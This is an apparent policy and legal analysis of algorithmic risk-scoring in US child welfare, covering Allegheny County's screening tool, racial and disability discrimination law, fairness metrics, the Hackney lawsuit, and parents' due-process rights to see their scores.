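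Results from Michigan point the other way. *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2022) found that foster care cut later maltreatment by about half and raised math scores by about a third of a standard deviation. The gains appeared after the children had left foster care, when most were living with their parents again, which suggests that the parents had made changes in the meantime. A companion paper, *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross), found that placement substantially reduced adult arrests, convictions and incarceration. A 2022 study of young children in Rhode Island, by Anthony Bald and colleagues, found that removal raised girls' test scores but had no detectable effect on boys.

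The Illinois and Michigan studies both measured adult crime and got opposite results, so the choice of outcomes cannot fully explain the conflict. The children whose removal was a close call were probably different. In a state that removes many children, such a child is in less danger at home than in a state that removes only the most serious cases. Foster care also differed, since children in Illinois in the 1990s often stayed in it for years, while most of the Michigan children went home fairly soon. Age may also matter, since Doyle's results favored staying at home most strongly for older children.

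All of these studies compare foster care with staying at home with whatever help the agency gave. The Michigan results might therefore mean that removal works well, or that the help at home was poor. Gross and Baron take the second possibility seriously and conclude that states need more effective services at home if they want to use foster care less without endangering children. Their findings do not show that removal is better than reasonable efforts, because nobody knows how many of the families who stayed together received them.

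### What a model of effects would need

To estimate what a housing grant would do for a particular family, a model builder would need records of which families were offered one, which received it and when. The grants would have to be assigned nearly at random, such as by a lottery for a limited supply. Otherwise caseworkers might have given them to the families they thought most likely to succeed, which would make the grants look more effective than they are. The builder should also measure outcomes with something other than the agency's own decisions, for the same reasons that removal is a poor proxy for harm.

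A single county might never have enough families to test which services work for whom. A standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need about 30 families in each group to detect a fall from 40% to 10%, but nearly 1,500 in each to detect a fall from 40% to 35%. To learn that the grant works for families like A but not for families like B, researchers would have to run the comparison within each type of family, then repeat it for childcare, drug treatment and every other service.

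No US child welfare agency appears to use a model of this kind. Randomized trials of risk tools do not provide the missing estimates, because they measure the effect of showing workers a score, not of helping a family. Even a good model of effects would not determine whether the agency's efforts were reasonable. If a service costs $40,000 and lowers the risk by five points, a judge still has to decide whether the agency should have paid for it.

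### Records about parents and records about agencies

The available data describe parents in far more detail than they describe the agency's help. Most of the possible predictors for Allegheny County's tool came from the histories of the people named in a referral. The federal rules quoted in *Suter* required each child's case plan to describe the services the agency offered and provided. But such a description is harder to count than an arrest, and it may not show whether the parent ever got an appointment.

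Scores based on the parents alone can miss what determines whether a child goes home. Moon, Saxena and colleagues studied families at an agency in a Midwestern state using two common assessments, one in which parents rate their own attitudes and one in which caseworkers rate how the family is functioning. The best model built from these scores was 86.4% accurate, mainly because most of the children went home. It identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not. A model that randomly predicted "not reunified" a fifth of the time would have identified 20%. The sample was small, with complete data on some measures for fewer than 150 families, but the result suggests that the assessments omit much of what keeps a child from returning. The missing factors could include a shortage of housing or a long wait for treatment.

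An agency could apply the same method to its own work. A program could use dated records to compute how long a family waited for a caseworker, how many days passed between a referral and the first appointment, and what share of the planned services began before the hearing. Reviewers in the federal Child and Family Services Reviews already rate a sample of each state's cases partly on whether the agency provided services to prevent removal. Automatic measures could cover every case and would give a parent's lawyer something specific to ask about. But caseworkers could game them, for example by referring a mother to a program that has no places in order to raise the count of referrals. The agency would also have to build a tool whose results could be used against it in court.

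### Measuring progress toward a family's goals in Toronto

A Canadian project has tried to measure progress on the plan that a family and its caseworker draw up together. The child welfare agency in Toronto was worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* uses records from 720 families whose cases closed by June 2025. The researchers gave a small language model the case notes from 100 of these families and asked whether each note showed progress on an activity in the plan. One researcher also labeled all 6,031 notes by hand.

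The model's labels matched the human labels fairly well in short cases and less well in long ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.60 for cases of up to 145 days, 0.40 for those of 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 for the longest. Most of the decline came from notes that the model wrongly counted as progress. For example, if the plan said that a family should strengthen its support system, the model tended to count any mention of support. It also missed some real progress because it didn't recognize a hospital's abbreviated name.

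A stronger model would probably fix many of these mistakes, but some notes were difficult for people too. One plan called for the agency to connect separated parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating instead. The agency's own staff could see reasons for and against counting this as progress. In the longest cases, the goals went out of date. A parent who was supposed to work on communicating better with a child might be placed under house arrest, and the caseworker would then have more urgent things to do than follow the plan.

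*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, August 2026) turns this measure into a risk score for deciding which families should get scarce support. A family's score is 1 minus the share of its notes that show progress, so a family with progress in 60 of 100 notes scores 0.4. Among 583 families, the average was 0.443 in inner Toronto and 0.385 in the outer city.

Their main argument is that when there is very little help to give, a more accurate ranking concentrates it more heavily on the group with the higher average score. For example, if two otherwise equal groups differ in average risk by half a standard deviation and there is help for 18% of families, a perfectly accurate ranking selects families from the higher-risk group about twice as often. If there is help for only 1.5%, the ratio is nearly four to one, compared with about 1.3 to one under a very noisy ranking. An agency may want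 that concentration if the families at highest risk also benefit most. If they don't, as with the family whose risk falls only from 60% to 55%, a more accurate risk score will more reliably pass over the families that the help would have kept together.

The Toronto score also doesn't separate a family's lack of progress from the agency's. If the seven-year-old's mother agrees to evening childcare and the provider has no place for eight months, the notes from those months may show little progress. Her score would then rise because the agency had not delivered a service she had accepted.

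## Checking for equal treatment by race, poverty and disability

A ranking that is accurate overall can still concentrate investigations on one racial group, poor families or disabled parents. US law is strictest about race, requires agencies to judge disabled parents as individuals, and gives poor parents little protection as a group.

### Forbidden grounds

The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee bars a state from treating people differently because of race unless it has an exceptionally strong reason. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a Florida judge had taken a girl from her white mother, who had married a Black man, because he expected the child to suffer from other people's prejudice. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the prejudice was real but unanimously reversed the decision, saying the law cannot "directly or indirectly" give effect to private biases. The judge's forecast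 may well have been right, so accuracy alone would not justify a risk score that used race.

A practice that affects one race more than another is harder to challenge. The Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal results do not violate equal protection unless the government intended them, and in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that foreseeing the results is not the same as intending them. Under these cases, a county would probably win if it kept jail records in its model because they predict removals, even if it knew that this would raise more Black families' scores.

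Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race discrimination in programs that receive federal money, including those run by state child welfare agencies. Federal regulations under Title VI long covered unintended unequal effects too, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private parties can sue only over intentional discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement against unequal effects, and that December the Justice Department removed such effects from its own Title VI rules.

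A separate federal rule bars agencies that receive federal foster care money from delaying or denying a placement because of the race, color or national origin of the child or the prospective parent, except in cases under the Indian Child Welfare Act. A matching tool trained on how long placements last might predict that children will stay longer with families of their own race. An agency that kept a child waiting for such a family would break the rule even if the prediction was correct.

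The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 both protect disabled parents. The ADA binds state and local governments, and Section 504 binds anyone who receives federal money. ADA regulations forbid eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary. In 2024 HHS issued a rule under Section 504 that forbids child welfare decisions based on speculation, stereotypes or generalizations about whether a disabled parent can safely care for a child. The rule also requires individual evaluations of parenting ability. Texas and 16 other states sued over it that September, so an agency should check which parts are in force before relying on it. The statutes themselves ban discrimination, with or without the rule.

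The Justice Department applied the same principle when it found that Arizona's child safety agency had discriminated against disabled parents. In one case the agency delayed returning a young child because of general concerns about the mother's autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), not because of anything she had done. A model that adds points for a diagnosis also generalizes about everyone who has it, although its generalization may be more accurate than a caseworker's.

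The Constitution provides no special protection based on poverty, but some state laws do. Connecticut, for example, tells courts not to base a finding about a child's best interests on the socioeconomic status of the birth parent or caretaker.

### What deleting a field achieves

The obvious way to comply with such a ban is to leave the prohibited information out of the model. Allegheny County's tool does not use race as a predictor, but screeners often know a child's race anyway, from the caller's description or the county's records (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026).

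Other predictors can act as proxies for a predictor that is left out. In the ACLU auditors' data, 27% of referrals of Black households involved someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other referrals, and 65% involved someone with a county jail record, compared with 40%. Among referrals with five or more people, the model put 47.4% of Black households and 30% of the others under the high-risk protocol, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. When the auditors retrained the model without the features that record whether someone had ever been in jail, on probation or on benefits, the gap was still 15.6 points.

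A similar problem arises with disability. Suppose a county has records on 1,000 parents. Of the 200 with a psychiatric record, 150 receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit, and so do 50 of the other 800. If the builder deletes the psychiatric field, the fitting procedure will shift some of its weight to SSI, because three-quarters of the parents on SSI have a psychiatric record. The deletion would therefore raise the scores of the 50 recipients without one. They probably have some other disability, since adults under 65 qualify for SSI only if they are blind or disabled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, in discussing Allegheny County, that enrollment in SSI and other public programs is strongly correlated with disability.

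Public records also cover poor families more fully than rich ones. A parent who uses a public clinic appears in the county's behavioral health data, while a parent with the same condition who pays for private therapy may not. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) raises the same concern about poor families and communities of color. The ACLU auditors found people whose records matched on every feature except whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioral health history. People whose records included such a history scored up to three points higher, enough to move a household from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18.

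The model lost almost no accuracy without the behavioral health data, which is a strong argument under the ADA regulation that the data were not necessary. But this may be partly because other fields contained the same information. If so, dropping the data would help disabled parents less than it appears to.

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a more thorough method in 2011. The builder includes the forbidden fact when fitting the model, so that its effect is not attributed to other predictors that correlate with it. The model then scores everyone using the same value for that fact. This removes much of the proxy effect, but the agency has to collect the sensitive fact, and if that fact is race, someone could argue that the method is itself a racial classification.

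### Calibration and error rates

Statisticians often test a score for fairness by comparing groups, and two of their usual tests, calibration and equal error rates, conflict. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the event, whatever their group. Error rates are equal if the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. For a model that predicts removal, the false positive rate is the share flagged among children whom no court removes, and the false negative rate is the share not flagged among those whom a court removes.

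Suppose a tool gives each child in two groups of 1,000 either a high or a low score. In both groups, courts later remove half of the children with a high score and a tenth of those with a low score, so the tool is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 200 |
| High score, and a court removes them | 250 | 100 |
| Low score | 500 | 800 |
| Low score, and a court removes them | 50 | 80 |
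| All removals | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) |
| False positive rate | 250 of 700 (36%) | 100 of 820 (12%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 300 (17%) | 80 of 180 (44%) |

Among families whose child no court would remove, those in group A are three times as likely to get a high score as those in group B. In group B, the tool misses a far larger share of the children whom courts remove. Both differences arise even though a high score means a 50% chance of removal in either group.

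The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be the group's removal rate, v the share of flagged children whom courts remove, and FNR the false negative rate. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

If the positive predictive value (v) and the false negative rate (FNR) are the same in both groups but the base rate (p) is not, the false positive rates must differ. The exceptions, such as a tool that never flags anyone by mistake, don't matter in practice. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2016. That same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many values.

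A builder could instead give group A the same error rates as group B. In group A, the tool would flag about 167 of the 300 children whom courts remove and 85 of the 700 whom they don't. About 66% of the children flagged in group A would be removed, against 50% in group B, so an investigator would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the family's group.

Calibration also has a drawback when the predicted event is something the agency does. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that within each band of scores, referrals involving Black children led to removal within three months more often than those involving white children. This does not prove that the tool is miscalibrated, because the bands are wide and the Black families' referrals tended to involve more and younger children. If it were miscalibrated, the standard fix would be to raise Black families' scores. That would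 predict removals more accurately, but if judges remove Black children too readily, it would also build that bias into the score.

### Neither measure is a legal test

Whether an agency violates equal protection or the text of Title VI depends on why it acted, which comparing scores with outcomes cannot establish. A large difference in error rates could still be evidence of intent to discriminate if the agency had no other reason for designing the model as it did. Equal error rates are more relevant to the rules on unequal effects, but lawyers applying those rules usually start with how often each group gets the unfavorable decision. They then ask whether the agency has a good reason for the practice and whether a less harmful one would work as well. The ACLU's retrained models are more relevant to that last question than either fairness measure is.

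Equalizing the error rates could also be unlawful. It usually requires a different threshold for each race, so a Black family and a white family with the same record could get different decisions because of race. A court would probably apply its strictest review to such a rule, even if the county adopted it to reduce discrimination.

The mismatch is greater for disability. A score could be calibrated and have equal error rates for parents with and without a psychiatric diagnosis even if no one considered how a particular mother's condition affects her care of her child. The duty to make that individual judgment is lost when the law is encoded, and comparing group averages does not restore it.

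### Screening before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals in Allegheny County from January 2010 to September 2019, excluding the severe reports that the county must investigate. Before the county introduced its risk-scoring tool in August 2016, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to send a referral for investigation if it involved a Black child. The study compares how investigation rates for Black and white children changed after that date. The comparison shows the tool's effect only if the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.

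| Gap between Black and white referrals | Before | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all referrals | 10.9 points | −3.3 |
| Investigation, same score and similar referral | 6.4 points | −3.1 |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 |
| Removal within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 |

The strongest result is for scores of 18 to 20, where the high-risk protocol makes investigation the default. The gap at these scores stayed smaller in the following years, while the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again. The default probably caused most of the reduction, because it left less to each screener's judgment. The differences between individual screeners also shrank. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without such a default may have other effects, which is relevant to states whose tools only display a score.

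The removal result is much less certain. The study estimated it by using the severe reports as a comparison group, since the tool plays no part in screening them. The margin of error on the estimated 1.7-point reduction runs from roughly zero to 3.5 points, so the tool may have closed none of the gap or nearly all of it. In a 2023 draft of the paper, the estimated effect on screening overall was smaller, at 2.0 points, but the effects on removals and on the highest scores were larger. The draft found that the screening gap in the top tenth of scores fell by 8.8 points from 10.6, but the top tenth is a narrower band than scores of 18 to 20, and the draft's main removal estimates covered only investigated families. Two of the three researchers built the tool, which they disclose.

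A smaller gap could result from more mistakes in white families' cases. The study therefore counts referrals that the county closed but that were followed by a removal within six months. These fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of referrals involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of those involving white children. Investigations with no removal within six months fell from 42.8% to 41.2% for Black children and from 37.0% to 35.6% for white children. The paper calls these false negative and false positive rates, but they are shares of all referrals, not the error rates defined above. In the high-risk band, investigations without a removal became more common for both races. Whether that is a bad result depends on whether those families got useful help.

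Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince reached similar conclusions in their second evaluation. Allegheny County reports that the tool and the policies around it closed 32% of the racial gap in investigations, 92% of the gap in opening cases for services, and all of the gap in removals within six months. It marks only the 92% figure as statistically significant. This evaluation and the one by Rittenhouse and colleagues both use the county's own records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of two separate places would be, although the county calls the match with other studies "striking". *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which also analyzed the county's data, found that the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

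### Why the audit and the evaluations disagree

The ACLU audit appears to directly contradict these findings. Under the county's high-risk protocol, the model would have labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk. The number of children explains only part of this gap, since Black households got higher average scores than other households of the same size. The auditors also found that the model ranked Black children less accurately than children of other racial groups.

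But the auditors compared the model's labels for two groups, using referrals from 2010 to 2014, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the county's decisions before and after it had the tool. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose there are 1,000 Black and 1,000 white households, and the model labels 330 of the Black households and 200 of the white ones high-risk, matching the audit's percentages. Before the tool, screeners investigate 70% of the high-risk Black households and 50% of the high-risk white ones. The new default raises both figures to 80%. Screeners investigate 40% of the other Black households and 35% of the other white ones, both before and after the change.

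| Households investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: high-risk | 231 | 100 | |
| Before: all | 499 | 380 | 11.9 points |
| After: high-risk | 264 | 160 | |
| After: all | 532 | 440 | 9.2 points |

The model still labels far more Black households high-risk, but the gap in investigations narrows because the county investigates 60 more white households and 33 more Black ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues think something like this happened in Allegheny County, where the tool seems to have added mainly high-risk white families to those investigated.

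Whether that counts as progress depends on what investigations do. If the extra investigations find white children in danger whom screeners used to overlook, equal treatment has made those children safer. But a Black mother who thinks the county investigates too many families like hers has gained nothing from the change. The evaluations suggest that the tool did not widen the county's racial gap, and they are better evidence on that question than the audit. The audit is better evidence on whether the county could have designed a tool with a smaller gap. It probably could have, with little loss of accuracy.

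### Where racial gaps arise

Outcomes can differ by race even when officials treat similar families alike, because rates of maltreatment may also differ. Poverty raises the risk of maltreatment, and Black families are more often poor. Baron and colleagues used the near-random assignment of calls to screeners and investigators in Michigan to estimate the racial gap among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Among these children, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children. The gap was concentrated among children who were in danger at home, so part of the problem may be that agencies leave too many white children in dangerous homes.

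This comparison is closer than calibration or error rates to the legal idea of treating like cases alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues applied a version of it to screening in Allegheny County and found an unexplained gap of roughly 9 to 10 points before the tool was introduced and 6 to 7 points after. They had to measure maltreatment by foster care placement within six months, which again raises the problem of using removal as a proxy.

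Baron and colleagues attribute at most 19% of the Michigan gap to hotline screeners and the rest to investigators. If a hotline tool eliminated the screeners' share, the 55% gap would fall only to about 45%. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied tools that agencies use during investigations, where most of the gap seems to arise. The study matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted such tools. The most common tool flags a child whose estimated chance of another confirmed report within a year is above 50%, and a supervisor then reviews the file.

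Confirmed maltreatment fell among Black and Hispanic children after agencies introduced the tools and did not change significantly among white children. It rose among children with high risk profiles, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment, and their effects varied between counties. An agency could therefore pass a test for racial bias while its tool increased intervention in poor families of every race. Federal civil rights law gives those families little basis for a complaint, although a state's poverty exclusion might give them one.

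### The Hackney case

The before-and-after studies of Allegheny County compare children by race but not by their parents' disabilities. The best-known evidence on disability is a single case, that of Andrew and Lauren Hackney. In October 2021 they followed their doctor's advice and took their seven-month-old daughter, who had been refusing her bottle, to a Pittsburgh hospital. The hospital treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. In November the county placed her in foster care.

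*Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes the lawsuit brought by Lauren, who has a mild intellectual disability, and Andrew, who has borderline intellectual functioning and lasting effects from a stroke. The hotline report that began the case said that "both parents and the aunt who lives in the household have intellectual disabilities" and that they did not seem to understand how often the baby needed food. According to the suit, the family fed her six to nine times a day, but the caseworker wrote down two or three. The suit also alleges that a nurse told the caseworker she would not send the child home because the whole family seemed to have disabilities.

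The tool's part in this is unclear. The Hackneys' lawyer, Robin Frank, told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had explained the case to the couple by saying, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk" (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*). Under county policy, caseworkers do not see the score, but this one may have seen it anyway or guessed, or the couple may have misunderstood. A report about a malnourished baby would probably have led to an investigation whatever the score. If the lawsuit's claims are true, people wrote the generalization about disability into the report and the file, and deleting every diagnosis from the model would not have removed it.

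Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in the fall of 2022. Two sources told the Associated Press that Justice Department lawyers had urged the complainants to file (WESA, 2023). Frank filed one complaint for the Hackneys and filed or helped with complaints for two other families, whose cases involved mental health conditions and recovery from addiction. She told the ABA Journal that the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment. Such investigations can end without any announcement, with a settlement, or with public findings, as in Arizona.

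Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, answered the complaint about disability by saying that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, manual or computerized, treats parents' mental health and substance use as important. That is a fair defense of asking about them, but it does not answer the legal objection, because an investigator can find out whether a father's condition stops him from feeding a baby, while a model treats all fathers with the same record alike.

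In January 2024 a judge let the county seek a permanent home for the girl with her foster parents. Her parents sued soon afterwards. Their lawyer said that the county had provided no services for the first five months, and that the caseworker had admitted not trying to find out which services they needed. If both claims are true, the county's failure to help would matter more to the case than anything in the model.

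### Bias audits under the 2026 grants

Projects under ACF's 2026 grant program could extend this evidence beyond a few places. But the grant notice bans spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion, including research, "to the extent permitted by law", and does not define which research that covers. ACF also scores applicants on their experience with "equity considerations" and asks about their experience with bias mitigation, so an agency could earn points for experience in work that the grant may not fund.

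Comparing calibration by race is arguably ordinary validation, which the notice requires, because a score that corresponds to different levels of risk for different racial groups is inaccurate for some families. Checking that the model complies with Title VI or the ADA arguably counts as legal compliance. A study designed to measure racial disparities, like the one by Rittenhouse and colleagues, looks much more like what the notice forbids. A cautious agency might drop all three to protect its funding. But ACF's own brief in favor of predictive models lists reduced disparities as a benefit, which nobody could have found without comparing results by race.

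An agency can still pay for these comparisons itself. Comparisons by race should be cheap, because agencies already record race for federal reporting. Comparisons by disability are harder, because the main records of disability are often the same benefit and treatment data whose use is in dispute. A county that deletes those data to protect disabled parents may also be unable to check whether the model treats them worse.

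## Notice, reasons and the chance to contest a score

A parent can't contest a score for counting her disability against her, or for using someone else's jail record, unless she knows the score exists. Whether the state must tell her is a question of due process, the Fourteenth Amendment's rule that a state may not take a person's liberty or property without fair procedures. The state owes due process to each person, so an accurate prediction does not satisfy it. Illinois, for example, owed Peter Stanley a hearing even if most fathers like him were unfit.

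### What due process gives a parent

Courts usually decide how much procedure is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge argued that the government should have held a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would help
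3. what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and in other ways

Eldridge lost. He could have a hearing afterwards, and the Court thought an earlier one would add little because these decisions rested mainly on doctors' reports.

In *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981), the Court applied this test to Abby Gail Lassiter, a mother who had no lawyer. She was in a North Carolina prison for second-degree murder when the county moved to end her rights to her son William. She tried to cross-examine the county's social worker at the hearing, and the trial court ended her rights.

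In Lassiter v. Department of Social Services, the Supreme Court called a parent's interest in a correct decision "commanding". It gave little weight to the cost of a lawyer and noted that the state also wants the right result. The risk of error without a lawyer depended on the case. It might be too high if experts testified and the parent was bewildered, but the Court thought a lawyer would have made no decisive difference for Lassiter. The Court weighed these factors against a presumption that the Constitution guarantees a free lawyer only to people who could be jailed if they lose. It voted five to four to let trial judges decide case by case whether a parent needs a lawyer.

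Justice Blackmun objected in dissent that an appeals court cannot tell from a transcript what a lawyer would have found. Anyone reviewing a score that nobody could contest has the same problem, because the file will not show the mistakes a challenge would have exposed.

Most states go further than *Lassiter* and give poor parents a lawyer by statute. The table shows the usual position, though details vary by state.

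| Stage | What the parent learns | Chance to be heard | Free lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline screening | Nothing | None | No |
| Investigation | The allegations, at first contact | An interview, and an appeal against an official finding | Rarely |
| Emergency removal | The grounds for the order | A court hearing within days | In most states |
| Adjudication | The agency's petition and evidence | A trial | In most states |
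| Termination | The petition and evidence | A trial with a higher burden of proof | In nearly all states |

In *Scholl v. Pavilonis* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania describes an emergency removal in Allegheny County. Caseworkers applied for an emergency order, and officials then took a two-day-old boy while his mother was still a hospital patient. The parents later sued.

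### Why an investigation triggers fewer rights

Parents get few procedural protections at the first two stages because courts do not usually treat an investigation as a loss of liberty. In *Croft v. Westmoreland County Children and Youth Services* (1997), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania wrote that a family's right to stay together does not include a right to be free from child abuse investigations. But it ruled for the parents over a caseworker's demand that the father leave home or see his daughter put in foster care. The caseworker was acting on an anonymous rumor that had passed through several people, and the court held that she needed evidence she could articulate before separating the family.

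The *Mathews* test gives a similar answer. An investigation can be frightening, but the family stays together unless the agency takes a further step. Hearings would also be very expensive. Allegheny County's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, so a half-hour hearing for each would take more than 40 hours a day. Sending the parent a letter about the score would cost far less, and the same test might support that.

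A parent can usually refuse to let an investigator into the house. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *In the Interest of Y.W.-B.* (2021) that an agency seeking a court order to enter must show probable cause, including a link between the suspected neglect and what it expects to find inside. A risk score alone should not meet that test, because it contains no information about the inside of the particular house.

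### Who sees the score

Families and their lawyers in Allegheny County could not find out their scores in 2022, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. Robin Frank, who later represented the Hackneys, said that many people did not know the county used a tool. Anjana Samant of the ACLU told the ABA Journal in 2023 that she knew of no agency that gave the score to parents under investigation or their lawyers.

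The county also withholds the score from investigators and later caseworkers, with good reason. An investigator who knows that a family scored 20 may look harder for signs of neglect and give less weight to a full refrigerator. Without the score, she has to rely on what she finds in the home, which makes her findings a fairly independent check on the screener's decision. Keeping the score from judges also prevents them from mistaking it for proof.

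But this also keeps the score out of the record that a parent can challenge. A lawyer can cross-examine the investigator about the refrigerator and never learn that the investigation began with a software default. If the default mistakenly relied on another man's jail record, the same error can raise the family's score the next time someone calls. When the county screens out a report, the parents are even less likely to find out about an error, because they may never hear about the call.

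The county could avoid most of this conflict by giving the score to the parent or the parent's lawyer, but not to the investigator. Larimer County, Colorado, planned something similar. In 2022, while the county was still testing its tool, one of its managers, Thad Paul, told the Associated Press that it was "unethical not to share the score with families". Oregon did not share its scores.

Disclosure would carry some risks. A score may draw on the records of everyone in the household, so a mother could learn about her partner's psychiatric treatment from a full list of inputs, or a violent partner could learn about hers. Parents might also wrongly present a low score in court as evidence of safety. The agency could show each adult only their own records and explain that the score is not a finding.

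### Have courts ruled on it?

No published decision appears to settle whether a parent may see a child welfare risk score. A family court may have ruled on this privately, since these courts often close their hearings and seal their files.

The Hackneys' lawsuit may eventually produce an answer. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss it, according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that thinks agencies remove far too many children. Such a refusal normally means only that the parents would have a valid claim if their allegations were true, but it also lets the case move toward discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. The couple's lawyers could then ask for the score. The county could reply that the score is irrelevant because the lawsuit, as Ward described it in 2024, was about what caseworkers allegedly did after the report came in, including withholding services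 and giving misleading testimony.

Rulings on other government scores give parents some support. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company that produced it kept the weights secret. The court allowed this partly because Eric Loomis could see his score and check the answers and public records used to calculate it. Allegheny parents have not been able to see their scores or check the information used to calculate them.

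In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that Idaho had violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set Medicaid budgets for disabled adults. In 2017, a judge in Houston ruled that teachers could take a due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores their school district used to fire them. But these people were losing benefits or jobs. A parent at the hotline stage has not yet lost anything that courts recognize, so an agency could argue that neither ruling applies until it seeks to remove the child, and by then it no longer uses the score.

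### Glaberson's argument

Even if parents had the right to see their scores, Glaberson would still object that the tool treats them as sources of information rather than as informants. She takes this distinction from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who defines an informant as someone who tells others what she knows and a source of information as someone from whom others merely extract facts. The seven-year-old's mother is an informant when she explains why nobody was home. In a risk model she is only a source of information, because the builder has already decided which facts about her to use and how much each will count.

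This can also affect what parents are willing to say. Glaberson describes April Lee, a mother who told a doctor she was struggling emotionally and suspects someone at the clinic then called the hotline. The agency removed her children. That could happen without a model, but a treatment record that raises future scores gives parents another reason not to ask for help.

Her third point is about who makes the rules. When an agency writes a policy, people can often read it and object, and some rules must go through public comment. New York City, for example, has a written policy on newborns whose parents already have a child welfare case. A programmer could produce much the same policy by giving earlier cases a large weight in a model, and the public might never notice. Citing the legal scholar Danielle Citron, Glaberson argues that parents then struggle to tell whether a decision came from a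 wrong fact or a bad rule.

The last point is the easiest to act on. An agency could publish its weights and thresholds and invite comments before adopting them, whether or not it agrees with her wider call to abolish the system. The first two points also apply to ordinary case files. NCCPR reports an experiment in which more than 400 caseworkers in Poland read the same facts about a family, some in a professional's words and others in a relative's. Those who read the professional's version reached more negative conclusions. Going back to paper files would not by itself give parents more of a say.

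### The ethical review

Before the tool went live, Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review from two outside academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley, and its Department of Human Services published the review in 2017. Dare and Gambrill argued that a fair judgment of the tool must compare it with the screeners, who were already making these decisions from the same kinds of records and had their own errors and biases. If the tool made fewer mistakes, it would wrongly burden fewer families and miss fewer children in danger. They could hardly imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument available.

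They attached conditions, including training, continued monitoring, enough money for services, and freedom for experienced staff to disagree with the score. They thought racial bias in the records mattered less here than in policing because a high score would lead to a closer look and an offer of help. But for some families the closer look leads to foster care, which many parents would find worse than an arrest.

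The comparative argument is a strong answer to critics who judge the tool against a perfect screener, but it does not answer a claim about procedure, because a parent can have a right to reply even to an accurate accusation. The nine issues in the review do not include whether the county should tell parents about the score or let them correct it. The reviewers call predictive models more transparent than the alternatives in the sense that evaluators can measure the models' error rates, but a mother cannot use an average error rate to find out whether her own file is wrong.

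Dare and Gambrill also advised the county to show the score only to trained staff who needed it, so that it would not stigmatize families. The county agreed, and concluded that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns because screeners could already see the same data. The restriction also helped keep the score from the families themselves.

### The Stapleton workshops

In 2022, Logan Stapleton and colleagues published the results of seven workshops with 35 people affected by risk-scoring models, including parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of nonprofit agencies. According to the county's 2024 summary, the responses were negative overall. Participants thought the models widened surveillance, repeated existing racism and made agencies seem more punitive. They wanted the models to exclude demographic data and ZIP codes, and they wanted families to have more say in how agencies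 use such tools. Some would have given the money spent on the models directly to families instead.

The county replied that these concerns did not appear justified. It pointed out that the participants had not seen the evidence of smaller racial gaps, and that some were complaining about child welfare in general. Both criticisms are fair, and 35 people in discussion groups cannot show how common a view is. But evidence about racial gaps would not answer a parent who wants a vote on the tool or thinks the money should be spent on rent.

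### What software can supply

A program could provide much of what a parent needs to challenge a score, and some of it would be cheap.

| Safeguard | What a program can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Save the score, the version of the model and the default on the screen | Tell the parent that the log exists |
| List of inputs | Show every record behind the score | Decide what one adult may see about another |
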